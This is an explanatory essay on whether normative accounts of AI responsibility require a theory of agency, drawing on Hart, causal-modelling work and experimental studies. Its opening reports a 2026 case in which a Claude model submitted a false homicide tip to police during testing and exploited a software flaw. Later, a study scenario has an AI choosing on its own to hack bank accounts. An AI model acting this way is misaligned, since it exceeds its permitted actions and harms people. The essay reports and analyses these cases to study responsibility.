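# Can normative accounts of AI responsibility do without a theory of agency?

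## What it means to ask whether responsibility needs a theory of agency

Debates about moral responsibility for AI concern who, if anyone, deserves blame or owes an answer when an AI system causes harm: the system, the company that developed it, or the person who used it. Philosophers developed most traditional accounts of responsibility with human beings in mind. Those accounts start from a person who does something and then ask whether she did it knowingly and freely. They are hard to apply to an AI system because philosophers disagree about whether such a system does anything at all in the relevant sense. Some conclude that nobody can say who is responsible for the harm without first saying what it takes for something to act, and so to be an agent. Others try to avoid that question by starting from the ways people already hold one another responsible, the good that blame does, or legal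 duties to pay for harm regardless of fault.

### The Philadelphia tip

A small incident from 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from the American company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips on unsolved murders. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case." It falsely reported that someone had been seen near the street named on the page, and it asked the police to get in touch.

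According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was at that moment "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the company later said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators, and officials have not explained why. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, seventy-two days after the event, and the police department says Anthropic told it on October 7.

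Anthropic made the matter public two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covers the submission of a sensitive form alongside other kinds of unintended behaviour, such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". But the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and in a statement carried by the Associated Press (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026) they reminded the company that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

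*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), on the website Bot Mutiny, quotes passages of Anthropic's report that add two details. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", but the page held no description of a perpetrator. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, although its message included a request for the police to make contact. Anthropic thought that Claude had probably just been making up sample text for its exercise and had not meant to deceive the police, but said this view might change with further analysis.

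That last remark resembles an excuse. If a bored clerk had typed the same words, people would want to know whether she meant the police to believe them, and they would blame her less if she had thought the form was a dummy. It is unclear whether Claude had any intention at all. It is also unclear whom the excuse would help, since it might reduce the model's blame without reducing that of the company that let it practise on live websites.

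The harm was slight and nobody disputes the main facts, so the open questions are almost all about responsibility. The case is also simpler than most in one respect, because Anthropic both developed and ran the system, leaving no separate user to share the blame.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

Much disagreement about AI and responsibility is about what the word "responsibility" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated its different meanings in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with an invented story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his ship, got drunk every night of the voyage, and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone aboard. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but the courts held him responsible.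 Hart sorted these uses into four senses, and each has a counterpart in Philadelphia.

- Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome, whether or not any praise or blame is due. The captain said this of the storms, and a storm can have it as fully as a person can. Claude Haiku 4.5 had it for the false tip. So did the people who wrote its instructions and connected it to the live internet.
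- Role responsibility consists of the duties that go with a post or a place in an organisation. The captain had it for his passengers before anything went wrong. Anthropic had it for the conduct of its own tests, and the police have it for sorting good tips from bad ones.
- Capacity responsibility is what the doctors vouched for: the ability to understand what law or morality requires, to deliberate about it, and to keep to a decision once made. Whether Claude has any of this is contested. Few would doubt it of Anthropic's engineers.
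- Liability responsibility is being open to a sanction for what happened. In law that means punishment or an order to pay. Hart recognised a moral counterpart too, in which a person is open to blame or owes amends.

Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A captain asleep in his cabin may have had the role without causing the wreck, and an insane captain may have caused it without the capacity to answer for it. So someone who says that Claude was responsible for the tip, meaning that the model produced it, does not contradict someone who says that Anthropic was responsible, meaning that the company was supposed to prevent such things. They would contradict each other only if both were talking about liability and each blamed only the party they named.

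Hart's senses of responsibility are also connected, and the most important connection here is that capacity is ordinarily a condition of liability. The doctors' opinion about the captain's mind was relevant because it would have been wrong to convict him if he had lacked the capacity. The dispute about agency and AI is largely about whether this condition holds in every case, and how much anyone must know about capacities in general before applying it.

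### Moral responsibility, backwards and forwards

From here on, "moral responsibility" means being a fitting target of praise or blame for something, or of a demand to justify it. It is close to Hart's liability in its moral form. Philosophers divide it further into attributability, answerability and accountability, according to which of these responses is in play. Blaming something does not make it a fitting target. People curse at printers and kick cars that will not start, and a mob can be certain that an innocent person is guilty.

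The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates moral responsibility with the example of a drowning swimmer. A passer-by who rescues the swimmer earns praise, and one who refuses to help may earn blame. The entry gives three conditions for responsibility that most analyses share. The person must be causally connected to the outcome and have had some control over events. She must have known, or been able to consider, what might follow. And she must have been free to choose, so that outside forces did not wholly determine what she did.

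Applied to the Philadelphia case, these conditions raise different questions about Claude and Anthropic. Claude's causal connection to the tip is direct, but whether it knew anything, in the sense the second condition requires, depends on what counts as knowing. Its instructions permitted form submissions but did not require this one, so it seems to have had a choice, if a language model can choose at all. Anthropic's staff can certainly know and choose, but they did not learn of the tip for ten weeks, so Anthropic's responsibility depends on whether they should have foreseen something like it. The conditions refer throughout to a "person" or a "subject", and so they assume that the candidate is the sort of thing that can be judged responsible, which is the point in dispute with AI.

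Judgments of responsibility can also be about the past or the future. Some are about who was at fault for a past harm, and others are about who has a duty to do what. The Philadelphia police made both kinds in one statement. They complained about the past when they called the delay unacceptable, and they made a demand about the future when they said the company "must strengthen its safeguards". The measures Anthropic announced were also about the future. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

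A duty about the future does not presuppose fault for the past. Even if no one at Anthropic could have anticipated the tip, they would still have had to prevent the next one once they knew of it. Such duties are attractive to anyone who hopes to leave agency out of the matter, because they can be assigned without deciding what went on inside the model in July. But they do not avoid the question of agency entirely, because a duty has to belong to something that can take it up and carry it out, which a storm, for example, cannot do. These duties shift responsibility from a party whose agency is in doubt to one whose agency most people grant without argument.

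### Agents, moral agents and theories of agency

An agent is something that acts, and whose behaviour can be credited to it as its own doing. A woman who jumps into a river acts, but a woman blown into it by the wind does not. Theories of agency differ on what explains this difference. In the computer industry, "agent" has a looser meaning: a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an agent in that sense when it visited the police website, but this doesn't show whether it was one in the philosopher's sense. "Autonomous" also has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computer scientists tend to use the word for a machine that can work for long stretches without a human in the loop, whereas moral philosophers use it for a being that acts on thoughts and motives of its own. Even plain verbs can mislead. It is hard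 to describe the case without saying that the model "wrote" or "sent" the tip, but these verbs don't establish agency in the philosopher's sense, since people also say that a thermostat switches the heating on.

A moral agent is an agent that can do right or wrong and, on most views, can be held responsible for it. Not everything that acts is a moral agent. A dog that steals a roast and a toddler who pulls a cat's tail both act, but neither does wrong in the way an adult would. There are therefore two questions about an AI system, whether it acts at all and, if it does, whether it is a moral agent.

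A theory of agency is an account of which conditions make something an agent or a moral agent. Candidates include rationality, emotion, cognition and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Philosophers have little consensus on which of these is essential, even for human beings. Having such a theory takes more than being able to tell agents from other things, just as most people can tell a grammatical sentence from a scrambled one but very few could write down the rules.

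A descriptive claim is about how things are. Descriptive claims include that the tip went out on July 18, that the instructions did not forbid forms, and that Claude was not trying to mislead anyone, though the last is much harder to check. A normative claim is about what ought to be done or who deserves what, such as that the delay was unacceptable or that companies must keep false reports away from the police. Some words are both descriptive and normative. Someone who calls Anthropic's instructions careless is saying that they left something out and criticizing the omission. People disagree about whether "agent" is purely descriptive or mixed in this way, and so about what kind of claim a theory of agency makes.

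### Three questions in one

The question of whether an account of AI responsibility can do without a theory of agency combines three questions, and on many views their answers differ.

1. Must someone be an agent for anyone to be morally responsible?
2. Must we have a theory of what agents are?
3. Must that theory be descriptive, and settled before the normative work begins?

Question 1 is about what responsibility itself requires. Question 2 is about what people need to have in order to judge responsibility, and question 3 is about the order in which they must proceed. A yes to question 3 implies a yes to question 2, but not the reverse. A yes to question 1 doesn't settle either of the others.

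Someone can answer yes to question 1 and no to the rest by holding that only agents can be responsible, but that we recognize agents well enough without a theory of agency. Murder trials offer a comparison. Only a living thing can be killed, yet courts tried people for murder for centuries without a theory of life, and biologists still do not agree on one. The courts did not need a theory because the victims had so obviously been alive.

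The comparison also raises a problem for this position. In the twentieth century, ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and the everyday understanding of life and death could not settle whether these patients were alive. Doctors and legislators had to define death. An AI system may likewise be a case that ordinary judgment about agency did not develop to handle, and for which a theory is needed. But the way doctors defined death counts against answering yes to question 3. When a Harvard Medical School committee proposed in 1968 to count irreversible coma as death, it gave practical reasons, including the burden on families and hospitals and the controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. It drew the line partly with these uses in mind, rather than first completing a neutral theory of death and then working out what followed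 for medicine. One may object to this approach, but it shows that needing a theory for borderline cases does not mean needing a finished descriptive theory at the outset.

The view that ethics must wait for a theory of agency therefore has to defend a yes answer to all three questions. Even a good argument that only agents can be responsible supports a yes only to the first.

Each question can also be asked about the AI system or about its developer, and the answers may differ. If only agents can be responsible, then Claude must be an agent before anyone may blame it for the tip, but it does not follow that Claude must be one before anyone may blame Anthropic. A company is itself an odd candidate for agency, since philosophers dispute whether it acts over and above the people who work for it. The Philadelphia police still addressed their complaint and demands to the company, and no one seems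 to have found this puzzling. The individual engineers are an easier case, because nobody doubts that they are agents, with or without a theory.

The two sets of answers can affect each other, however. If Claude is only a tool, Anthropic's staff caused the false tip by using it carelessly. If Claude is an agent, even a limited one, the episode is more like an employee's misconduct, for which an employer may bear less blame, or a different kind. And if Claude is not an agent and the staff could not have foreseen what it would do, there may be no one to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. So even someone who cares only about the developer's share of the blame may need to know whether the system is an agent.

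## Causal responsibility and what it leaves out

Causation is the obvious starting point for an account of responsibility without agency, because an investigator can trace the causes of a harm, whether storms or people, without deciding whether any of them acted. If moral responsibility were just causal responsibility plus other conditions that don't involve agency, nobody would need a theory of agency to judge an AI case. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed tests of causation precise enough to show how much of moral responsibility causation can explain.

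### From the but-for test to causal models

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest at the moment an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have started a fire. The forest would still have burned if either one had been absent, so by this test neither caused the fire.

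The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that event. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, illustrate the test with three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes two people, but all three lift it. Under the but-for test, none of them caused the rescue, since the other two would have managed. Under the NESS test, all three did, because each belongs to a pair that could lift the trunk only together.

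The weak point of the NESS test is the word "sufficient". In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone does not, so the test seems to make Claire a cause of a death that David plainly caused. Wright responded by adding the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death with or without this condition. He also sees no natural place to stop adding conditions, since Pamela must also have had no immunity to the poison and received no antidote.

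Structural causal models deal with this by stating explicitly, in equations, how some variables depend on others. In the forest example, let L, M and F equal 1 if there is lightning, a dropped match and a fire, respectively, and 0 if not. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is F = min(L, M). To find out what would have happened without the match, one sets M to 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and calculates F.

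Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl used such models to define causation. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some change to the other factors, with technical restrictions on which changes count. If L is set to 0, the fire depends on the match, so the match is a cause even though the lightning did strike.

On Halpern's account, what counts as a cause depends on the model. He takes a case from Wright in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first factory can only discharge all 15 units or none, the second factory's discharge is not a cause, because it never determines whether the injury occurs. But if the first could have released 4 units, the second factory's 13 would then have determined whether the injury occurred, so its discharge is a cause. Halpern sees this as an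 advantage because it turns a vague dispute about causes into a clearer one about which model best describes the world.

But someone has to choose the model, and the choice is partly normative. Braham and van Hees discuss a man who promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. They leave the Queen out of the model because nobody expected her to water it, and they accept that there is "no normatively neutral way of arriving at responsibility judgements".

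Agency can enter at the same stage. Halpern describes a legal doctrine about intervening causes. If Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire. If Bob throws the cigarette maliciously, the law does not treat Anne as a cause. If an AI developer is in Anne's position and its system is in Bob's, whether the developer caused the harm under this doctrine may depend on whether the system can act deliberately.

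### Degrees of responsibility and blame

The definitions so far determine only whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of how much a cause mattered. An event's degree of responsibility is 0 if it is not a cause and 1/(k+1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event decisive.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. When the winner takes all eleven votes, no single vote decides the result. Five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before any of the remaining six became decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When the result is already 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has degree 1, while the five losing voters have degree 0. These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since those of the six winners add up to 6. Chockler and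 Halpern also note that each winning voter has degree 1 whether the result is 1–0 or 100–99, although a voter in the larger election might feel less responsible.

The measure matches some human judgments. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on a game in which members of a group counted triangles. The formula predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. But every candidate for responsibility in the game was a person, so the result doesn't show whether people would apply the same formula to a storm.

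The formula applies to storms as well as to agents. Suppose the heating in a greenhouse goes off on a freezing night and the seedlings die. Three things happened at the same moment, each enough to stop the heating: a storm brought down the power line, a wrongly set thermostat switched off the boiler, and a language model that manages the building sent a shutdown command. Each would be decisive only if the other two were absent, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If a gardener had also pulled the plug at that moment out of revenge, all four would have 1/4. The formula does not distinguish the gardener from the storm. Halpern's own calculation for the forest fire likewise gives the lightning and the arsonist 1/2 each.

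Chockler and Halpern say they left out intentions and alternative actions "by design", although moral questions seem to require both. They also say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

They come closer to moral responsibility with a second measure, the degree of blame, which takes into account what the agent believed before acting. It is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility in the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by the probability the agent gave each situation. Suppose ten marksmen in a firing squad all shoot, knowing that exactly one of them has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But if each thought he had a one in ten chance of holding the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A child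 who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1, but may well have a degree of blame of 0.

In the greenhouse example, this measure distinguishes the gardener from the storm because the storm has no beliefs to enter into the calculation. It does not determine what to enter for the language model. The model could no doubt produce a sentence about what frost does to seedlings, but whether that means it believes anything is part of the dispute about agency.

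Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use what someone should have believed. If a doctor gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects, his degree of blame is 0 based on what he actually believed, but high if he should have read about them and checked the patient's blood pressure. That standard makes sense for doctors because they have a duty to inform themselves. Applying it to the language model raises the question of whether the model can have duties.

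### Where the formulas assume an agent

Accounts that aim at moral responsibility from the start add conditions about the agent. Braham and van Hees require that the person's conduct result from "an appropriately autonomous choice", that it be a causal factor in the outcome, and that the person have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Braham and van Hees devote most of their work to the third condition. Suppose two snipers shoot the same victim, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first could not have saved the victim, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death, and they consider that enough to hold him responsible. They measure how well each option would have let a person avoid being a cause, given what others could be expected to do. They then ask whether it would have been reasonable to demand the better option. They excuse a driver who hands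 over his car at gunpoint because it would be unreasonable to demand that he refuse.

Braham and van Hees argue much less for the first condition. They assume that the people in their models can reflect on their beliefs and desires, control what they do, and respond to reasons. They acknowledge that they take these concepts as given rather than defend them. The assumption is harmless for their examples, which are about voters, herders and snipers.

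Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, takes up their approach for machines and wants a definition that needs "only a minimal notion of agency". On his account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- Control: the agent had control over its action.
- Causation: the action caused the outcome.
- Knowledge: the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently.

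Beckers devotes most of the paper to the second and third. He rejects both the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation because each misidentifies the cause in some cases.

Beckers objects to the NESS test with a case of two assassins, the first slightly faster than the second. The first assassin's bullet kills the victim, who collapses and so escapes the second bullet. To connect the first shot to the death, the NESS test has to work link by link, from the shot to the hit and from the hit to the death. Now suppose the first assassin never fires and the second kills the victim. By the same method, the first assassin's failure to fire meant that his bullet did not hit, which allowed the second bullet to hit and kill the victim. The test therefore implies that the first assassin caused the death by not shooting, which Beckers calls absurd.

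The Halpern–Pearl definition avoids that result but goes wrong in another case. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills a prisoner with his own gun. A's loading did not cause the death. This should remain true if C would have held his fire had B shot, but the definition then counts A's loading as part of a cause, because the prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger.

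Beckers therefore uses his own definition, the counterfactual NESS test. It requires that a chain of NESS causes run from the action to the outcome, and that the agent had an alternative that would not have produced the same outcome along that chain or part of it. The first assassin's not shooting fails the second requirement, because his alternative was to shoot, and his bullet would have killed the victim by a route already contained in the longer chain. A's loading the gun fails the first requirement, because B never fired, so no chain runs from the loaded gun to the death.

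For the knowledge condition, Beckers first asks whether another action would have made the outcome less likely by the agent's own estimate. If not, he asks whether another action would have made the agent less likely to be its cause. He shows why the order matters with an example of a bomb wired to two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first switch and set off the bomb. By turning on the second, he makes an explosion certain but lowers the chance that his own choice will be its cause from 60% to 40%. A rule based only on the chance of being the cause would excuse him for guaranteeing the explosion.

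Beckers discusses the control condition in only a few sentences. Philosophers dispute the condition because it is connected to free will, but he thinks that for current AI systems we can simply count any action that results from "the correct operation of its program" as under the system's control. He then assumes that the condition is always met, and notes that Braham and van Hees, who call it the "Agency Condition", do the same.

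So agency is an input to both accounts. In the greenhouse, the thermostat did what it was built to do, so by Beckers's criterion it had control over switching off the boiler. So did the language model, provided its software ran without error. The storm does not meet the criterion because it has no program, but the gardener has no program either. The criterion therefore does not explain why the gardener is a candidate for responsibility and the storm is not. It is also unclear what "correct operation" means for a language model, since its software can run without error while the model does something its developer never wanted, as with the false tip in Philadelphia.

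Beckers does not claim to offer a complete theory. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame but necessary for it, and he hopes that AI systems will use his definition to avoid becoming responsible for harm. Stipulating an agent is harmless for that purpose, since an engineer knows which outputs the system selects. But when the dispute is about whether a system can be responsible at all, stipulating that it is an agent assumes much of the answer. Some researchers go further than stipulation and use causal models to define what an agent is.

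### How people pick causes when an AI is involved

Ordinary people pick out causes without any of these formulas. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how people do this when an AI system is involved. In five online studies, British and American participants read a fictional story about a digital bank robbery. In the basic version, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack into hundreds of accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how far each party had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the losses, and how likely they would have been without it.

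The first study had 50 participants. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causation and 78 for blame, and Brown 42 for causation and 45 for blame. The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The third, with another 160, swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Version of the story | Causation: human | Causation: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
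|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

Participants attributed most of the causation to whoever chose the crime, except when an AI ordered the hacking and a human carried it out. In that case, they attributed more to the human. They also blamed humans more than AIs for the same choice, giving a blame rating of 94 to a human who decided to hack the bank and 74 to an AI that did.

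The first row matters most for a purely causal account. Participants in that case thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, so by their own estimates the outcome depended on both about equally. If it did depend on each, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give both a 1. Yet participants rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as having little autonomy and therefore focused on the person giving the orders, although they did not measure perceived control directly. If that is right, ordinary judgments of causation already include a view about agency, and an account based on those judgments relies on that view too.

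The last two studies, with 160 participants each, added other parties. In the fourth study, a developer had either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or failed to run such tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the malicious user when it had ignored the test, and about as causal as the AI when it had failed to run any. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

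The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where Brown only asked for money, his causation rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single system. Brown did the same thing in both, so it is hard to believe that describing the software in more detail halved his real contribution.

These findings are about people's judgments, which may be mistaken, and Carro and Lagnado call their approach "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Yet they say that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, since participants still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. But that idea concerns whether anyone meets the conditions of responsibility, not whom people will blame, and people can blame someone who does not meet those conditions. For the same reason, the AI's high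 blame ratings do not show that it was a fitting target of blame. The studies are more useful for predicting what juries will do, because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

### What a complete causal record would settle

One might still hope that better records would largely settle who is responsible. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that nobody can assign responsibility for the actions of AI agents without "explicit provenance", a continuous record of what each component did and who supplied it. They have in mind cases where several add-on skills each pass a safety review but break a regulation when one agent combines them, and every party blames another.

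The proposal first measures each party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions had been removed or neutralised. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to this number if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have foreseen the harm. The shares add up to 1, with any remainder going to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification.

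The measure has the same problem as the but-for test. If two companies' add-ons were each enough to cause the harm, removing either one does not change its probability, so the measure assigns zero contribution to both and all the responsibility to the institutions. The problem looks fixable, since the NESS test and causal models were developed for such cases.

A harder problem appears in a worked example, in which an AI agent carries out tasks on websites. Hu and colleagues trained a monitor to recognise steps that tend to come before failure, such as a badly aimed search query (an estimated failure risk of 51%) and leaving the site to search on Google (43%). They attribute the first to the skill's developer, who failed to set limits on retrieval, and the second to the platform's operator, who failed to restrict navigation. But a log of the agent's steps shows only that it typed the query.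 To say that the developer ought to have prevented this is to make a further claim about the developer's duties. The risk figures also show only that such steps often precede failure, not that they cause it. Hu and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that decisions about foreseeability, authority and obligation require human judgment.

A full record could still show whether a harm came from one faulty component or from a combination, and what warnings each party had received. It could also clear some parties of responsibility. Braham and van Hees hold that no one is morally responsible for an outcome they did not contribute to, so on their view, proof that a company's software played no part would end the case against the company. Beckers notes that there may be exceptions, such as a parent's responsibility for what a child does.

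The record cannot determine who is a candidate for responsibility. Hu and colleagues decide that in advance, with a list that assigns every component to the human party that developed, deployed or maintains it. Whatever a language model contributes therefore counts towards the share of some person or company, and the model can never have a share of its own. That may well be a sensible policy, but it does not come from the logs, which would be the same if the list named the model as a party in its own right.

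## The argument that only agents can be morally responsible

One reason for keeping a language model off a list of responsible parties would be that it is not an agent and that only agents can be morally responsible. Many people find the second claim obvious, but it rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Blame for an act is fitting only if one can credit the act to its target.
2. One can credit an act to a target only if the target had control over it and some grasp of what it was doing.
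3. Only agents have this kind of control and grasp.

It follows that only agents are fitting targets of blame.

If "agent" just means something whose behaviour counts as its own doing, the conclusion follows from premise 1 alone and we learn very little from it. It would not help anyone decide whether Claude was responsible for the false tip in Philadelphia, because it is unclear whether the tip was Claude's own doing. Premise 2 makes the argument informative by specifying capacities that an investigator could look for.

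But "control" must mean more than it does in Beckers's criterion, which even a thermostat meets. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) lists agential capacity as a separate condition, alongside causal responsibility, control and knowledge. She argues that present systems do not meet the agential capacity condition, though future ones might.

### Excuses and exemptions

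The best evidence for premise 2 is what people accept as a reason not to blame someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the main distinction, between excuses and exemptions, to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), though the terms come from Gary Watson. An excuse shows that a particular act did not express ill will or disregard, without casting doubt on whether the person is generally a responsible agent. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has an excuse. An exemption applies when nobody could reasonably demand better behaviour from the person in the first place.

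Strawson's examples of exempt people include children and people with severe mental illness. He thought others tend to regard them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Anthropic responded to the false tip by cutting off internet access and changing the training. This fits Strawson's description, although employers also retrain staff whom they blame.

Suppose four people each send the police a false tip about a murder. One is a sleepwalker who types it without knowing he is at a keyboard. He has an adult's capacities but isn't exercising them, so he neither controls nor understands what he is doing. Another is a four-year-old who dictates the tip into her mother's phone as part of a game. She controls what she says and means to say it, but she doesn't understand what the police do with a tip or why a false one is wrong.

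The third is a clerk who is forced to type at gunpoint. She knows what she is doing and responds to reasons, since she types because of the threat. But like the driver in Braham and van Hees's example who hands over his car at gunpoint, she lacks a fair chance to use her capacities in any other way. We can attribute the tip to her without blaming her for it, so her excuse is not evidence for premise 2. Her excuse does presuppose that she is an agent, because it only makes sense to ask whether a demand was reasonable if the person could have understood it.

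The last sender comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann acquired her values in the normal way. Neuroscientists then secretly give Beth the same values, and Beth approves of them on reflection. If those values lead both women to send false tips, Beth has as much control and understanding as Ann. Mele nevertheless says that Beth has only "ersatz self-government", because others imposed her values on her. If he is right, premise 2 is incomplete, because the control must also be the person's own. But one can also hold that Beth is as responsible as Ann, because nobody fully controls how they acquire their values.

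The idea that responsibility requires control and understanding explains why people excuse both sleepwalkers and children, whose situations otherwise have little in common. That is a good reason to accept premise 2, although Strawson himself thought that the practice of blaming needed no such theory to support it.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential account of this kind of control in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and they rely on a type of example introduced by Harry Frankfurt. In one version, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if he wavers. Jones does it without wavering, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own.

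Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, calls the power that Jones lacks "regulative control" and the power he has "guidance control". A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from a mechanism, meaning a process such as ordinary deliberation, that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza test whether the mechanism responds to reasons, not whether the whole person does, because Jones, with Black standing by, would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had, but his deliberation, left alone, might have gone differently.

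The test for responsiveness has two parts. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains them with the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50.

- Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons. To test for it, one imagines the same process at work with different reasons. If the ticket had cost $5 million, would the buyer have seen that as a sufficient reason not to buy it? If she would, but would not have seen $6 million as too much, her process is not receptive enough. What she recognises has to form an understandable pattern, and it has to include some moral reasons.
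- Reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Here a single possible case is enough, in which she sees a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza ask for so little because they think that a process that can react to one reason can react to any. Many critics reject this.

The test for ownership concerns the person's history. On Fischer's account, people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually as they grow up. They come to believe that their choices affect the world and that those choices make them fair targets of praise and blame. Fischer and Ravizza accept the odd consequence that a philosopher who sincerely concludes that nobody is ever a fair target of blame would escape responsibility.

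Three of the four senders fail these tests. The sleepwalker would have typed the same words whatever the reasons. The child does not yet recognise the relevant moral reasons or take responsibility for how she decides. Beth responds to reasons but fails the ownership test. The clerk passes both tests, since she would stop typing if the gunman left. The theory therefore has to explain her excuse in some other way.

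Todd and Tognazzini argue that the responsiveness test is too easy to pass. They imagine Tony, who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony cannot see that this person's pain is a reason not to slap them, though he can see this about everyone else. He recognises plenty of reasons and acts on some of them, so he passes the test. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that someone with such a strange pattern of recognition fails the test. But then Tony would also escape blame for slapping anyone else, whose pain he does recognise as a reason.

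One fix is to require that the person could have recognised the specific reason present in the situation. This requirement would also matter for AI systems, since software may respond to a consideration in many settings but fail to in another.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Some kinds of blame may require more agency than others. The philosopher Susan Wolf tells a story about an evil dictator who raises JoJo to be like him. As an adult, JoJo tortures his subjects. He wants to do it and is glad that he wants to. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that torture is wrong.

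Watson replied by distinguishing two senses of responsibility, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it reflects on them. JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him because it expresses his values, and Watson regards saying so as a serious moral judgment. Holding someone accountable also involves demanding better conduct and penalizing them if they fail to meet that demand. This can be unfair, so a person may not be accountable if terrible circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn to respect the standard of conduct.

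David Shoemaker argued for a third kind of responsibility, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A person is answerable for what she did if one can ask her to justify it. On his view, attributability is about a person's character, answerability is about her judgments, and accountability is about her regard for others.

Shoemaker uses the example of a serial killer's mother to separate attributability from answerability. She cannot stop caring about her son, although she judges him worthless. Her love reflects something about who she is, but asking her to justify it would be pointless. Shoemaker then uses a married couple, George and Martha, to separate answerability from accountability. In one version, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary and misses her hints that she would like something else. She is disappointed and holds him answerable.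 In the other, she discovers that he is having several affairs and holds him accountable by swinging a golf club at him.

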